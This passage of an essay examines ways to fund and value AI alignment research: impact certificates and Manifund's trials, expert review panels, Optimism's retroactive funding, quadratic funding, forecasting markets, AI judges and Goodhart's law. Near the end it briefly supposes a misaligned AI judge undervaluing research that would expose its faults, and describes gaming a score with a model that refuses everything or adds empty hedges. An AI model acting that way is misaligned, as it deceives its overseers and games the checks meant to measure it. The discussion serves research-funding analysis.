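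Three students founded OPTIC and offered its certificate to investors in March 2023. Co-founder Saul Munn kept 22%, and three investors bought the rest. Domenic Denicola paid $3,306 for about 66%, which valued the project at roughly $5,000. The students held their first tournament in April, with 31 competitors, and by autumn they were planning three more. Five judges then valued every project in the trial, and Alexander offered to buy each certificate at the median valuation. He and Manifund's Austin Chen thought this was too little for two projects they especially liked, so together they added $10,000. OPTIC's final price was $9,200, of which Denicola's share was $6,072, Munn's was $2,024, and the other two investors' was about $1,100 combined.

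Denicola's 84% profit depended on that late change of mind. At the judges' median, only one project in the trial made money for its investors, a series of workshops at the University of Maryland on rational thinking and effective altruism (the movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good). Max Morawski, who taught there, expected about ten students and got sixty. He had sold the entire certificate to an investor, Benjamin Cosman, for $300, so when Alexander bought it for $7,500, all the money went to Cosman. Alexander regretted that and invited Morawski to ask him to cover some of his other expenses.

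### What a certificate is worth

An investor has to estimate the chance that the project succeeds, the reward if it does, and how long the money will take to arrive. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of earning $100,000 in two years, and the investor wants a return of 20% a year. The certificate is worth

0.2 × 100,000 / 1.2² = $13,889

today. A researcher who needs $10,000 must therefore sell 72% of her project and can keep 28%.

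This assumes that a retroactive funder will certainly pay for a success. If investors think the chance of payment is 50%, the certificate is worth $6,944, and she can't raise $10,000 even by selling all of it. The funder would have to promise $200,000 instead of $100,000 to offset this risk, just as the donor with doubtful credit had to promise a larger top-up for each device.

| Assumption | Value today | Share she must sell to raise $10,000 |
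|---|---|---|
| Reward certain after a success, paid in two years | $13,889 | 72% |
| Paid in three years | $11,574 | 86% |
| Paid in four years | $9,645 | Cannot raise it |
| Paid in two years, but only an even chance that anyone pays | $6,944 | Cannot raise it |

Each year of waiting takes a sixth off a certificate's price. This seriously handicaps alignment research, because it can take years to learn whether a method works on more capable models. Impatient investors would prefer projects whose merits show quickly.

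Certificates do solve one problem with prizes, because they let researchers enter without risking their own savings. The researcher with $80,000 in savings would not risk $60,000 on a 30% chance of winning $250,000, and the foundation would have had to offer about $2 million to change her mind. If the prize is paid in a year, an investor who wants a 20% return would value the whole claim at $62,500. She could cover her $60,000 in costs by selling 96% of it. An investor who backs many such projects can expect some of them to win, so he needs a much smaller premium for the risk than she did.

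But she would then have only 4% of the prize left, or $10,000. If she stopped trying hard and her chance of success fell from 30% to 10%, she would lose only $2,000 on average. The moral hazard that a prize was supposed to remove would return, and the investor would have to deal with it. He would have to judge her ability beforehand and monitor her effort afterwards, as a grant-maker would. Investors in start-ups handle this by paying in stages and insisting that founders keep a large stake, but keeping a large stake is hard when selling nearly all of it barely covers the project's costs.

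### Where the savings would come from

Drescher thinks impact markets could make some funders ten or even a hundred times more efficient. In one example, a foundation supports conferences, and only one in five turns out well. If the foundation waits and buys only the successful conferences, it can pay five times the cost of each and spend no more per success than if it had funded all five upfront. It also saves the time it would have spent assessing all five organisers.

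Paying only for successful conferences does not by itself save the foundation money. If each conference costs $10,000 and one in five succeeds, the foundation still spends $50,000 per success, because the price has to cover the four failures. The foundation saves time because investors assess the organisers instead, but the investors will want to be paid for that work. The market is an improvement only if investors choose better than the foundation or can choose at lower cost. If one in three of the conferences they chose succeeded, each success would cost $30,000, and the foundation and investors could share the $20,000 saved.

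Investors might well judge very small projects better than large foundations can. A large foundation can't justify spending a week investigating a $5,000 request from an unknown researcher, but a former colleague may already know how good she is. Drescher co-founded AI Safety Impact Markets to help independent researchers and tiny think tanks in this position. It planned for evaluators to award impact credits to people who had backed successful projects early, and for governments and foundations to buy the credits as companies buy carbon credits. In 2023 the system did not yet let investors make a profit. Drescher was asking knowledgeable donors to share what they had given to, and signing up other donors who wanted to use this information in their own giving.

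Sharing this information seems useful even if no one ever trades a credit. The comparison with carbon is harder to accept. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so buyers can treat all tonnes as equivalent. Alignment research has no such unit, so a buyer would have to look at the project behind a credit to know what it was worth.

When a cheap project turns out to be very valuable, impact certificates can give the gain to the researcher or investors instead of the funder. When Manifund announced a market on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, a reader pointed out that a funder could get a project worth $10 for a $1 grant if that was all it cost. If the funder instead buys the result at its full value, it pays $10, so the researcher or her investors keep the other $9 and the funder gains nothing by its own standards. Another reader replied that the funders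 in this market had already had the chance to make ordinary grants, so the obvious bargains were gone. That is a good reason to let grant-makers choose first and leave the rest to investors.

The funders in that market also had a pricing rule meant to avoid overpaying. Suppose a fund would have given a conference $20,000, believing it had a 50% chance of going well. If an investor pays the $20,000 instead and the conference goes well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000. An investor who agrees with the fund about the odds breaks even on average. If he has to wait a year and wants a 20% return, he needs to believe the conference has at least a 60% chance of going well. The rule therefore rewards investors only for knowing something the fund does not, or for finding someone who can do the job for less.

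### The forecasting projects of 2023

Investors put $33,220 into the 18 projects in Alexander's trial. The judges valued the results at $21,125, and the extra $10,000 for OPTIC and Manifolio brought this to $31,125. Manifolio is a tool that works out how much to bet on Manifold, a prediction market that used play money.

| Project | Paid by investors | Final price of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
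| Maryland workshops | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC | About $3,900 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio | $4,000 | $9,200 |
| Paper on forecasts of long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| The other 14 projects | About $22,000 | $3,225 |

Investors did worse than the totals suggest, because the final prices include shares that founders had kept. Munn and Manifolio's creator took about $4,300 between them, so investors got back at most $26,800 of their $33,220. They should have expected to lose money, because Alexander had said beforehand that he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, and the prices they paid implied that the projects were worth a total of $45,000. Some investors may have been happy to donate the difference.

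The choice of projects was more worrying than the losses. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise markets on Polymarket, where people bet real money. It did what it promised, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many existing markets. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its creator had valued it at $20,000, which put investors off. He built it with his own money, and Alexander and the other judges thought it was worth $6,000. With a normal grant, he could have asked for what it cost to build.

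The market often failed to direct money towards what the final buyers valued. It is difficult to say how much of that was the investors' fault, because the buyers had never done this before and investors had no past purchases to learn from. Alexander himself gave the trial four out of ten. He described the market as "in many ways fake", since it had a single group of buyers with a small budget and a fixed date for selling.

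Six months was also too short for one of the more ambitious projects, in which Devansh Mehta was using hypercerts to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it low values, partly because it was unfinished, while the fifth thought it was worth $50,000. The median was $1,000. Alexander had hoped to reward results instead of predicting them, but valuing an unfinished project meant predicting again. He let Mehta and his main investor either take the $1,000 or wait until the project was complete. Alexander would then pay up to $10,000 if he thought it had succeeded and nothing if it had failed. Most alignment projects would probably raise the same difficulty after six months.

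Chen invested in Manifolio, a tool for users of a site he had co-founded, and was also a judge and one of the final buyers. Alexander decided not to worry about this conflict of interest in a small test, especially as Chen was giving away more than he stood to gain. A larger market would need a rule against such conflicts, because a judge who owns a certificate can raise its price.

### Securities law and charity-only payouts

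Under American law, someone who invests in a project hoping to profit from other people's work has probably bought a security. The seller must then register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission or qualify for an exemption, and registration is far too expensive for a $5,000 project. In 2023 Manifund dealt with this by selling only to accredited investors, whom the law presumes can look after themselves. These investors needed a net worth above $1 million, or an income of at least $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 for a married couple).

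This excluded most of the people who might know which unknown researchers are good. For its 2024 market, Manifund let anyone invest, but paid the proceeds in money that investors could only give to charity. If someone invests $100 and the certificate doubles in value, she can direct $200 to charities. She can deduct the $100 from her taxable income as a donation, but gets no deduction for the gain, as Astral Codex Ten explained.

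A payout that can only go to charity is worthless to someone who wants to get rich. It appeals to people who would have donated the money anyway, since they may get to donate it twice. The market then draws on existing donations and brings little new money into research, although new money is one of the main reasons to involve investors. It can still reward good judgement, because people who pick well end up with more money to give. One reader who discussed the 2024 market disliked even this, preferring to let established funds decide where the money went.

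### Essay contests and community projects

Between the two Astral Codex Ten rounds, Manifund tried certificates in several other settings. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays about the risks from AI, with a first prize of $50,000. Manifund invited contestants to sell part of their possible winnings. An author who thought she had a 10% chance of first prize would value that chance at $5,000, while an investor who thought she had a 20% chance would value it at $10,000. If they agreed on a valuation of $7,500, both would expect to gain from the sale.

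The author and the investor can't both be right about the odds, and the author knows more about her essay, so the investor should wonder why she wants to sell. Most contestants declined to take part. Manifund turned only five essays into certificates, none of which won, and gave the experiment two out of ten in its review of 2023. It had approached Open Philanthropy too late for an official partnership. The money would also have arrived after the authors had finished writing, so it could insure them against losing but could not pay for their research.

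Manifund officially partnered with the newsletter ChinaTalk on a contest that offered $6,000 for essays predicting China's future. Manifund expected 50 to 100 entries, but the list of past rounds on its site shows only nine. Contestants found the certificates confusing, and no investors took an interest.

The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, paid $16,000 to 12 projects that served users of the prediction market. Manifund used it to test changes such as having judges make offers every month instead of only at the end. Founders accepted no offers before the last round, because the offers covered only the work done so far and founders expected their projects to become more valuable. Founders found the judges' comments more useful than the prices. Judging also took so much time that fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month.

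In earlier rounds, certificates were rarely traded after their initial sale, so Manifund added an automated trader that was always willing to buy or sell. People traded more, but prices were too high because anyone who thought a certificate was overpriced could sell only if they already owned some, which left optimists to set the price. Stock markets partly avoid this by letting pessimists borrow shares and sell them. The best projects in the fund had received no money from investors beforehand, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

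### The 2024 round and the missing payout

The second Astral Codex Ten round was a more serious test. Alexander and his advisers first gave ordinary grants worth $1.35 million to 33 projects, and rejected applicants could then offer certificates. The potential buyers were the next round of ACX Grants and four established funds that said they would consider buying. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund focus on the long-term future, while the other two support animal welfare and the effective altruism movement. Investors could look up what all four had funded before. Manifund roughly estimated that the potential buyers gave away $5 million to $33 million a year.

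Alexander had kept AI safety out of his earlier impact markets because investors might profit from projects that could also have done great harm. This time he admitted AI safety projects after screening them. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists 53 certificates, and investors gave 12 of the projects the minimum they had asked for. Cameron Jones got money to run an online Turing test, in which people try to tell a language model from a human. According to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the certificate for the AI Safety Tokyo group's first year also reached its minimum.

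Investors put in about $50,000 in total, less than 4% of what Alexander gave in grants. They received roughly a quarter of the shares, since the prices they paid valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total. Around a third of the investment came from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi. When few investors appeared, Manifund used his gift of about $17,000 to recruit 24 people and give each of them $500 to invest, with an extra $5,000 for one who had written particularly thoughtful comments. Most of the recruits enjoyed choosing projects, but some found the auctions and valuations very confusing, and some strongly disliked being told to seek a profit.

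The investors also had little assurance of being paid. Replying to a reader on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he had set aside no money for buying certificates, so they would compete with new applications for whatever he had to give the following year. He also warned investors that he would not buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, and that he might never hold another round. He was honest about these risks, but he offered nothing like the escrow that made the vaccine commitment believable.

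Manifund expected the funders to make their awards in 2025. That autumn Alexander received 654 new applications and funded 42. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had not yet got to the certificates and would announce those awards when they happened. No payment to the investors seems to have been publicly announced since then. Some funders may have bought certificates quietly, and projects may have failed or fallen short of Alexander's minimum. But people considering another round have no published results to consult, and they would be sensible to assume that payment could come late or not at all.

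### Manifund's verdict, and what it funded instead

By the spring of 2024 Manifund was less enthusiastic about certificates. It had struggled to attract investors and admitted that it had still not found "a use case where certs led to better funding decisions". It had to recruit retroactive funders, investors and founders at the same time, and each group had little reason to join without the others. Retroactive funders were the hardest to convince, because most donors think of their money as making something new happen and see little point in paying for work that already exists.

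By its own accounts, Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects in 2023, only $45,000 of it through certificates. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million, mostly through regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person choose the grants. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, used his budget to make nine grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing costs to alignment researchers working with Ethan Perez, and another $200,000 two months later after seeing their progress.

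Regranting uses the same local knowledge that investors are supposed to bring, without anyone having to price the finished work. Aschenbrenner's second payment also depended partly on results. But a regranter who chooses badly loses none of her own money, although the donor can decline to renew her budget. In a working impact market, investors who judge projects badly would run out of money without anyone having to identify them.

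### Companies instead of certificates

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were speaking, but nobody signed up. He still considers impact markets the best way yet known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, and thinks the new wealth from AI makes this a good time to revisit them. But he has given up on his original plan to prove their worth through small trials, because people with the judgement of a good start-up investor are scarce and the benefits for small projects don't justify the effort of setup.

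He may be right, but if impact markets work only at a large scale, they are hard to test, because a donor would have to commit many millions before learning whether they work at all. Chen hopes language models will make unusual assets cheaper to value, which could make smaller markets worthwhile.

He mainly suggests that founders set up companies instead of charities. People invented certificates because American charities can't sell shares or distribute profits. A company can sell shares to a small charitable fund when it starts. If the company does good work, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay it a prize, sign a purchase commitment, or buy the early investors' shares at a higher price. Courts and lawyers already know how to deal with companies, so nobody would have to invent ownership rules. Founders who worry about pressure from shareholders could form a public benefit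 corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit.

This would suit a team that expects to work together for years and might have paying customers, such as one that tests models for hidden triggers. It suits a single paper less well. The researcher who sold 72% of one project to raise $10,000 could keep everything she earned from her next idea. If she sold 72% of a company instead, the investors would also be entitled to most of what her next idea earned, unless she started another company. She might also have to pay tax. If a company received the $100,000 reward after spending $10,000, American federal tax at 21% would take $18,900 of the $90,000 profit. The claim would then be worth about $11,300 to investors at the start, and she would have to sell 89% of it to raise the same $10,000.

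Company ownership could also change what the team works on. A retroactive funder might pay once in several years, whereas customers pay every month, so shareholders may press the company to serve customers. The team would then work more on faults that already cost businesses money, which firms have reason to fix without donors' help. A public benefit corporation can resist this pressure, but it still needs income to pay its staff.

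Much of the best AI safety work also takes place in existing nonprofits such as METR and Resolution, which could not easily become companies. Chen plans demonstrations with pretend money for these nonprofits. Manifund would publicly estimate how much good projects and funds have done, starting with the funds that donors might give to, and try to persuade donors that its estimates are better than anyone else's. Investors would then have some idea of what a finished project might sell for before they risked real money on it.

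## Deciding what finished research was worth

Investors who buy certificates and researchers who hope for awards depend on someone later judging what the work is worth. Optimism's founders expected this to be easier than predicting the work's value in advance, and it often is. Once the work is finished, a reader can check a proof, another team can repeat an experiment, and a funder can count the companies that use a new training method.

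Alignment research is harder to value because a method may matter only for AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of proving a theorem about debate. The theorem would be worth $10 million if developers one day rely on debate to check advanced systems, and a funder thinks there is a 10% chance of that. Before the work starts, the project is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million = $200,000. Once the proof exists, it is worth $1 million, because the funder knows that the team succeeded but still has to guess whether anyone will need the theorem. A judge who puts the chance that developers will rely on debate at 1% would value the proof at $100,000, and one who puts it at 30%, at $3 million.

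Waiting longer to judge research can help. It would have helped the judges of the Inverse Scaling Prize, who awarded prizes for several trends that larger models soon reversed. But a longer wait also lowers what investors will pay for a certificate, and some questions stay open however long the funder waits. For example, if a rival team would have found the same proof six months later, the first team's contribution was to bring it forward by six months, but nobody can observe what the rival would have done.

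### Expert panels

The most obvious way to value research is to ask a panel of experts. The best evidence on how consistent panels are comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021 its organisers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results.

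Many of these papers were close calls, and counting the borderline cases as agreement lowers the disagreement to 16%. But the committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, with only three papers on both lists. A paper that one committee singled out therefore had about a one in nine chance of being singled out by the other. The committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, not just its quality. Even so, a sponsor who pays only for the best paper of the year may be choosing the winner almost at random.

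Larger panels would reduce the role of luck. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. If reviewers' errors are independent, doubling the size of both committees would raise this to about 0.74. Experience alone does not seem to have made the process more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR, another large conference, would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

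These committees judged papers as soon as they were written. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 papers seven years later and found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with how often other researchers had cited them. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Among rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), so scores explained about 5% of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale). This is a reason to pay later, since a funder who waits can see which papers influenced other researchers. Influence is only a rough guide to value, though, because researchers can spend years citing work in a direction that turns out to be useless.

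Alignment researchers also disagree about which directions are worth pursuing, and a larger panel does not resolve the disagreement. If half the field thinks interpretability is the best hope and half thinks it will fail on advanced systems, the verdict on an interpretability paper depends on which reviewers the funder invites. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that scores from different specialities may not mean the same thing.

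A small experiment came close to the task a retroactive funder of alignment research would face. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers how much good nine grants had done, four years after Open Philanthropy made them. Most participants first made estimates in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in an app, and they compared each grant with a reference grant, which they then compared with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Each estimate was a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

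The participants then talked for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed, but only in the sense that their ranges overlapped. For example, for a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one range ran from −16 to 54 and another from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100. Sempere considered the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy, since people may have given in to social pressure.

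Sempere also tried to calculate the value of the Oxford group's work directly. He multiplied rough guesses, such as a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030 and a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain. He concluded that the group had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.081 percentage points, although the guesses he listed multiply to about 0.16. When he replaced them with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, the answer rose to 0.52. This sixfold increase came entirely from changes to his calculation, since nobody had learned anything new about the group in the meantime.

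The experiment took roughly three to five person-hours per grant. Sempere estimated that just half to two full-time staff could assess all 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruist funders make each year, but he recommended slower methods for important decisions.

### Paying for careful reviews

A few hours is not long to assess a difficult mathematical paper, and most reviewers work for free. The Alignment Journal, which opened for submissions in 2026, pays its reviewers and adds a bonus for early reviews. While planning the journal, its founders expected to pay $500 to $2,000 per review and an average of about $3,000 per paper. One schedule they considered was $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early, would earn $1,200. By the founders' estimate,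 a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so paying reviewers would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

The journal also publishes a summary of the review with each paper. In the founders' plan, a reviewer earns an extra $300 for writing the summary, which covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. A retroactive funder would learn much more from it than from a decision to accept or reject. The founders tried paid reviews and summaries at a conference in 2025, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They had feared that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

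Paying reviewers may lead them to quarrel with editors over who deserves the bonus, and editors may favour their friends. Some experts, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, cannot accept the money, though the founders planned to let them direct it to charity. But unpaid reviewers may be hoping to please an editor or hold back a rival. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that such motives matter less when reviewers are paid for good work. This is plausible, but the Alignment Journal is too new to test it. In October 2026 its site still listed four papers that needed reviewers, two of which had none.

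Someone also has to pay the reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that covers the cost by charging authors £1,950, which would be a lot for an independent alignment researcher. The Alignment Journal relies on donors instead. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, acknowledge in *An alignment journal coming soon* that the journal could fail by becoming a bottleneck where people chase status, or by wasting researchers' time.

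Even an excellent review leaves much of the pricing problem unsolved. A reviewer who spends a week on the debate theorem can establish that the proof is correct and new, but whether the theorem is worth $100,000 or $3 million still depends on how likely developers are to use debate.

### Votes and metrics

Optimism has tested retroactive funding on a much larger scale than anyone in AI safety. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* estimates that Optimism gave out more than $100 million over four rounds. Selected community members voted on how to distribute most of the money.

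The third round, in late 2023, overwhelmed the voters. *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024) reports that 145 of them had to consider 643 applicants, after reviewers had rejected 967 others for breaking the rules. Voters spent 16 hours each on average, which would have allowed about 90 seconds per applicant, but in practice they chose which ones to look at. An applicant needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything, so applicants sent voters many private messages asking for support. Several voters complained that it felt like a popularity contest.

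The rewards were also surprisingly equal. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP (Optimism's own currency), less than seven times the median of 45,000. The real differences in value were probably much larger. For example, many of Sempere's researchers attributed most of the value of nine grants to one of them.

Part of the reason may be that Optimism paid each project the median of its votes. Suppose five voters know that a project is exceptional and propose 500,000 OP, while twelve who have barely looked at it propose 40,000. The median is 40,000, while the average is about 175,000. The median makes it harder for a few friends of a project to inflate its reward, but it also prevents a well-informed minority from raising the reward. That would be a serious drawback in alignment research, where only a handful of people may understand a paper.

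In the fourth round, in 2024, Optimism restricted entry to projects that ran their own programs on its network or related ones. Voters decided how much weight to give measures such as the number of transactions, rather than judging projects individually, and a formula used those weights to calculate the rewards.

| | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| What people voted on | Individual projects | Weights for measures of use |
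| Average time per voter | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| Median reward | 45,000 OP | 13,000 OP |

The top fifth of applicants now received about 70% of the money. In Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, 71% of the voters surveyed agreed that the new system measured impact more accurately than individual reviews had. But some voters chose measures on a logarithmic scale, apparently without realising how much this favours small projects. On such a scale, a project with 10,000 transactions scores 4 and one with 1,000 scores 3, so ten times as much use brings only a third more credit. Most of the measures also depended on guessing which accounts belonged to real people rather than bots.

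Even with these measures, voters disagreed about what mattered. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone analysed the votes and found three distinct blocs. His organisation, Open Source Observer, which built the measures, argued after the sixth round that no change to the voting process would work without a consistent way of measuring impact. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* concludes that it is still hard, even in hindsight, to tell how much good a project did, how much of that good the project caused, and how different kinds of project compare.

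Optimism at least had relevant data, because a program that people use leaves a public record of transactions. The nearest equivalents for alignment research are citations and downloads, which are weak evidence of whether a method will work on future systems. Researchers might also start to pursue citations and downloads for their own sake.

### Matched donations

A funder can also let donors decide, by adding to their gifts. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula for this, known as quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

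total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the donors' gifts, and the sponsor pays whatever part of the total the gifts don't cover. Four gifts of $25 produce a total of (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, so the sponsor adds $300, while one gift of $100 produces 10² = $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

The formula corrects the free-rider problem that makes people give too little to public goods. When four people have each given $25, an extra dollar from any of them raises the project's total by about $4. Each person keeps giving as long as another dollar of project funding is worth at least 25 cents to her. If they all stop at that point, another dollar of funding is worth 4 × 25 cents = $1 to the group, which is what it costs. More generally, the project gets the amount that is best for the donors as a group if they know what it is worth to them and decide independently.

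The same formula rewards cheating. If the person with $100 pretends to be four people, her project receives $400.

| Gifts | Donors pay | Sponsor adds |
|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four of $25 | $100 | $300 |
| A hundred of $1 | $100 | $9,900 |

Real donors can achieve the same thing by colluding. Suppose four AI companies each want to spend $1 million on a favourite project. If each funds only its own, the sponsor adds nothing. If they agree that each company will give $250,000 to each project, every project receives $4 million, and the sponsor pays $12 million in total, even though perhaps only one company values each project.

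In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) suggests using this system to fund safety research. AI developers would have to pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk of a disaster. The government would use some of the money to match developers' contributions to research projects. Developers would have a reason to choose useful projects, because research that reduced the risk would also reduce their fees. Trout therefore expects that the government would need to do little vetting.

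This has the advantage of using what developers know about their own systems. It would be hard for a company to pose as several companies, but a few large developers who know one another could easily collude. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against both. The bigger difficulty is that developers would pay for whatever lowered their fees, so if the experts overlooked a danger, developers would have no extra reason to fund research on it. Matching therefore moves part of the valuation problem to the experts who estimate the risk. A sponsor could also use the formula for finished work, but few members of the public who donated could tell an important theorem from a trivial one, the same problem Optimism's voters faced.

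### Forecasting the verdict

A funder can have a panel review only some papers by getting other people to predict its judgments. Suppose there are 200 finished papers and a thorough review costs $3,000, so reviewing them all would cost $600,000. The funder could instead open a market for each paper, in which traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the panel judges the paper valuable. After trading ends, the funder picks 20 papers at random and sends them to the panel, at a cost of $60,000. Traders in the other 180 markets get their money back. The funder can then use the final prices to decide how to reward all 200 papers, because traders had a reason to price each one as if the panel would read it.

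However, this incentive is weak. If a share costs 50 cents and a trader knows that the panel would approve the paper 70% of the time, she expects to gain 20 cents if the paper is drawn. The chance of that is only one in ten, so she earns 2 cents on average and has 50 cents tied up until the panel decides. The funder could let her stake the same money on ten papers, since on average only one of them will count, but she might then owe more than she has if more than one is drawn.

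If the panel read only the paper with the highest price, the funder would save more, but traders would have an incentive to mislead the funder. Suppose that paper A trades at 75 cents and has an 80% chance of approval, while paper B trades at 20 cents and has a 60% chance. A trader who knows this can make at most 5 cents a share on average by buying A. She can make more by selling A until its price falls below 60 cents and buying B until its price reaches 60. The panel then reads B, and she makes about 20 cents a share on average. Her sales of A are cancelled, so she loses nothing on them, but the funder overlooks the better paper.

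The same problem affects decision markets, in which a funder uses prices to choose between proposals and can observe only how the chosen ones turn out. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that the funder has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and increase the stakes on unlikely options to compensate. If proposal A has a 5% chance of being chosen, the funder multiplies all gains and losses on A by 20. A trader who sells a share worth 80 cents for 65 cents then loses 0.05 × 20 × 15 cents = 15 cents on average, the same as if the funder were certain to choose A. But the funder must then occasionally back a proposal it thinks is weak, and traders need enough money to cover losses 20 times as large.

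Researchers have tested markets on a related question: whether published findings in psychology and economics hold up when another team repeats the study. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) combined four projects covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. Market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time, and averaging participants' survey answers worked almost as well. This suggests that researchers know a good deal about which results to trust, and that a funder could learn much of it from a survey.

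A market on a panel's verdict can only predict opinion, whereas a replication gives traders an outcome that does not depend on anyone's taste. A market on verdicts may still be fairer than a single panel, because its price reflects what a typical panel would say and depends less on which reviewers read the paper. But if the experts share a mistaken view, traders profit by predicting the mistake. For some alignment work, the funder could instead ask about a later fact, such as whether a method for detecting deception still works on models released two years from now, though traders would wait longer for their money. In the meantime, the funder could find out who forecasts well by having people predict a panel's verdicts on older papers and checking those predictions within weeks.

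### AI systems as judges

All of these methods would be cheaper if AI systems could judge research, which OscarD suggests might eventually happen. The Alignment Journal's survey of such tools describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one AI-written review without a score, at less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, especially for finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weakest at judging how new and significant a paper was. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

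The Unjournal has compared AI ratings with those of its paid experts. In early results on about 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models agreed with the experts roughly as well as the experts agreed with each other, though with wide margins of error. *Just Ask the Model*, which also uses the Unjournal's evaluations, treats its results as a lower bound because the models had no elaborate set-up. But matching the level of agreement between experts is not a demanding standard, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

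The best argument for AI judges is that a funder could afford to use them repeatedly. Each year, better models with access to later results could reassess every alignment paper from 2026. For experimental work, an AI system might rerun the original tests on the newest models. The funder would then have less need to guess which methods will matter for future systems, and could raise or lower its offers as evidence came in.

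There are strong arguments against relying completely on AI judges. A larger panel of people is more reliable because its members make partly different mistakes, but asking the same model a hundred times does not remove a consistent bias. Researchers and investors would also have to trust a judge that nobody has built yet, chosen by a funder who might prefer a verdict that costs less. And if the judge is misaligned, it might undervalue research that would expose its faults. People would then need a reliable way to check its judgements, which is one of the problems alignment research is trying to solve.

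A funder could start by using AI systems for tasks that people can check, such as finding errors in proofs and repeating experiments. If the funder also let the AI systems set prices, it could send a random tenth of the papers to a human panel, as in the market for 200 papers. The panel would catch many careless valuations but would probably miss any bias it shared with the AI systems.

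## Gaming the measure that triggers payment

A funder that cannot afford expert review of every result may base payment on a score instead. For example, it could offer $100,000 for a training method that makes a model lie less often on a standard test. The score is a proxy measure, an observable number used in place of the value the funder cares about. Once money depends on the score, people have a reason to raise it in ways that add no value.

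In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law has since come to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four variants of the law, which often occur together.

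Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. If a score equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest score tends to mean picking a large error too. If quality and error vary equally across training methods, a method that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no inexact measure can avoid this. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest variant to deal with, because a funder that knows the size of the error can discount high scores.

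Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a score outside the range where it was informative. Among ordinary chatbots, fewer false statements may well indicate greater honesty. But a model that refuses every question makes no false statements, and nobody would want to pay for it.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, better-trained models might be more accurate and also express doubt more often. A researcher could train a model to add "I'm not sure" to its answers, which would raise its score for expressing doubt but would not make it better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones.

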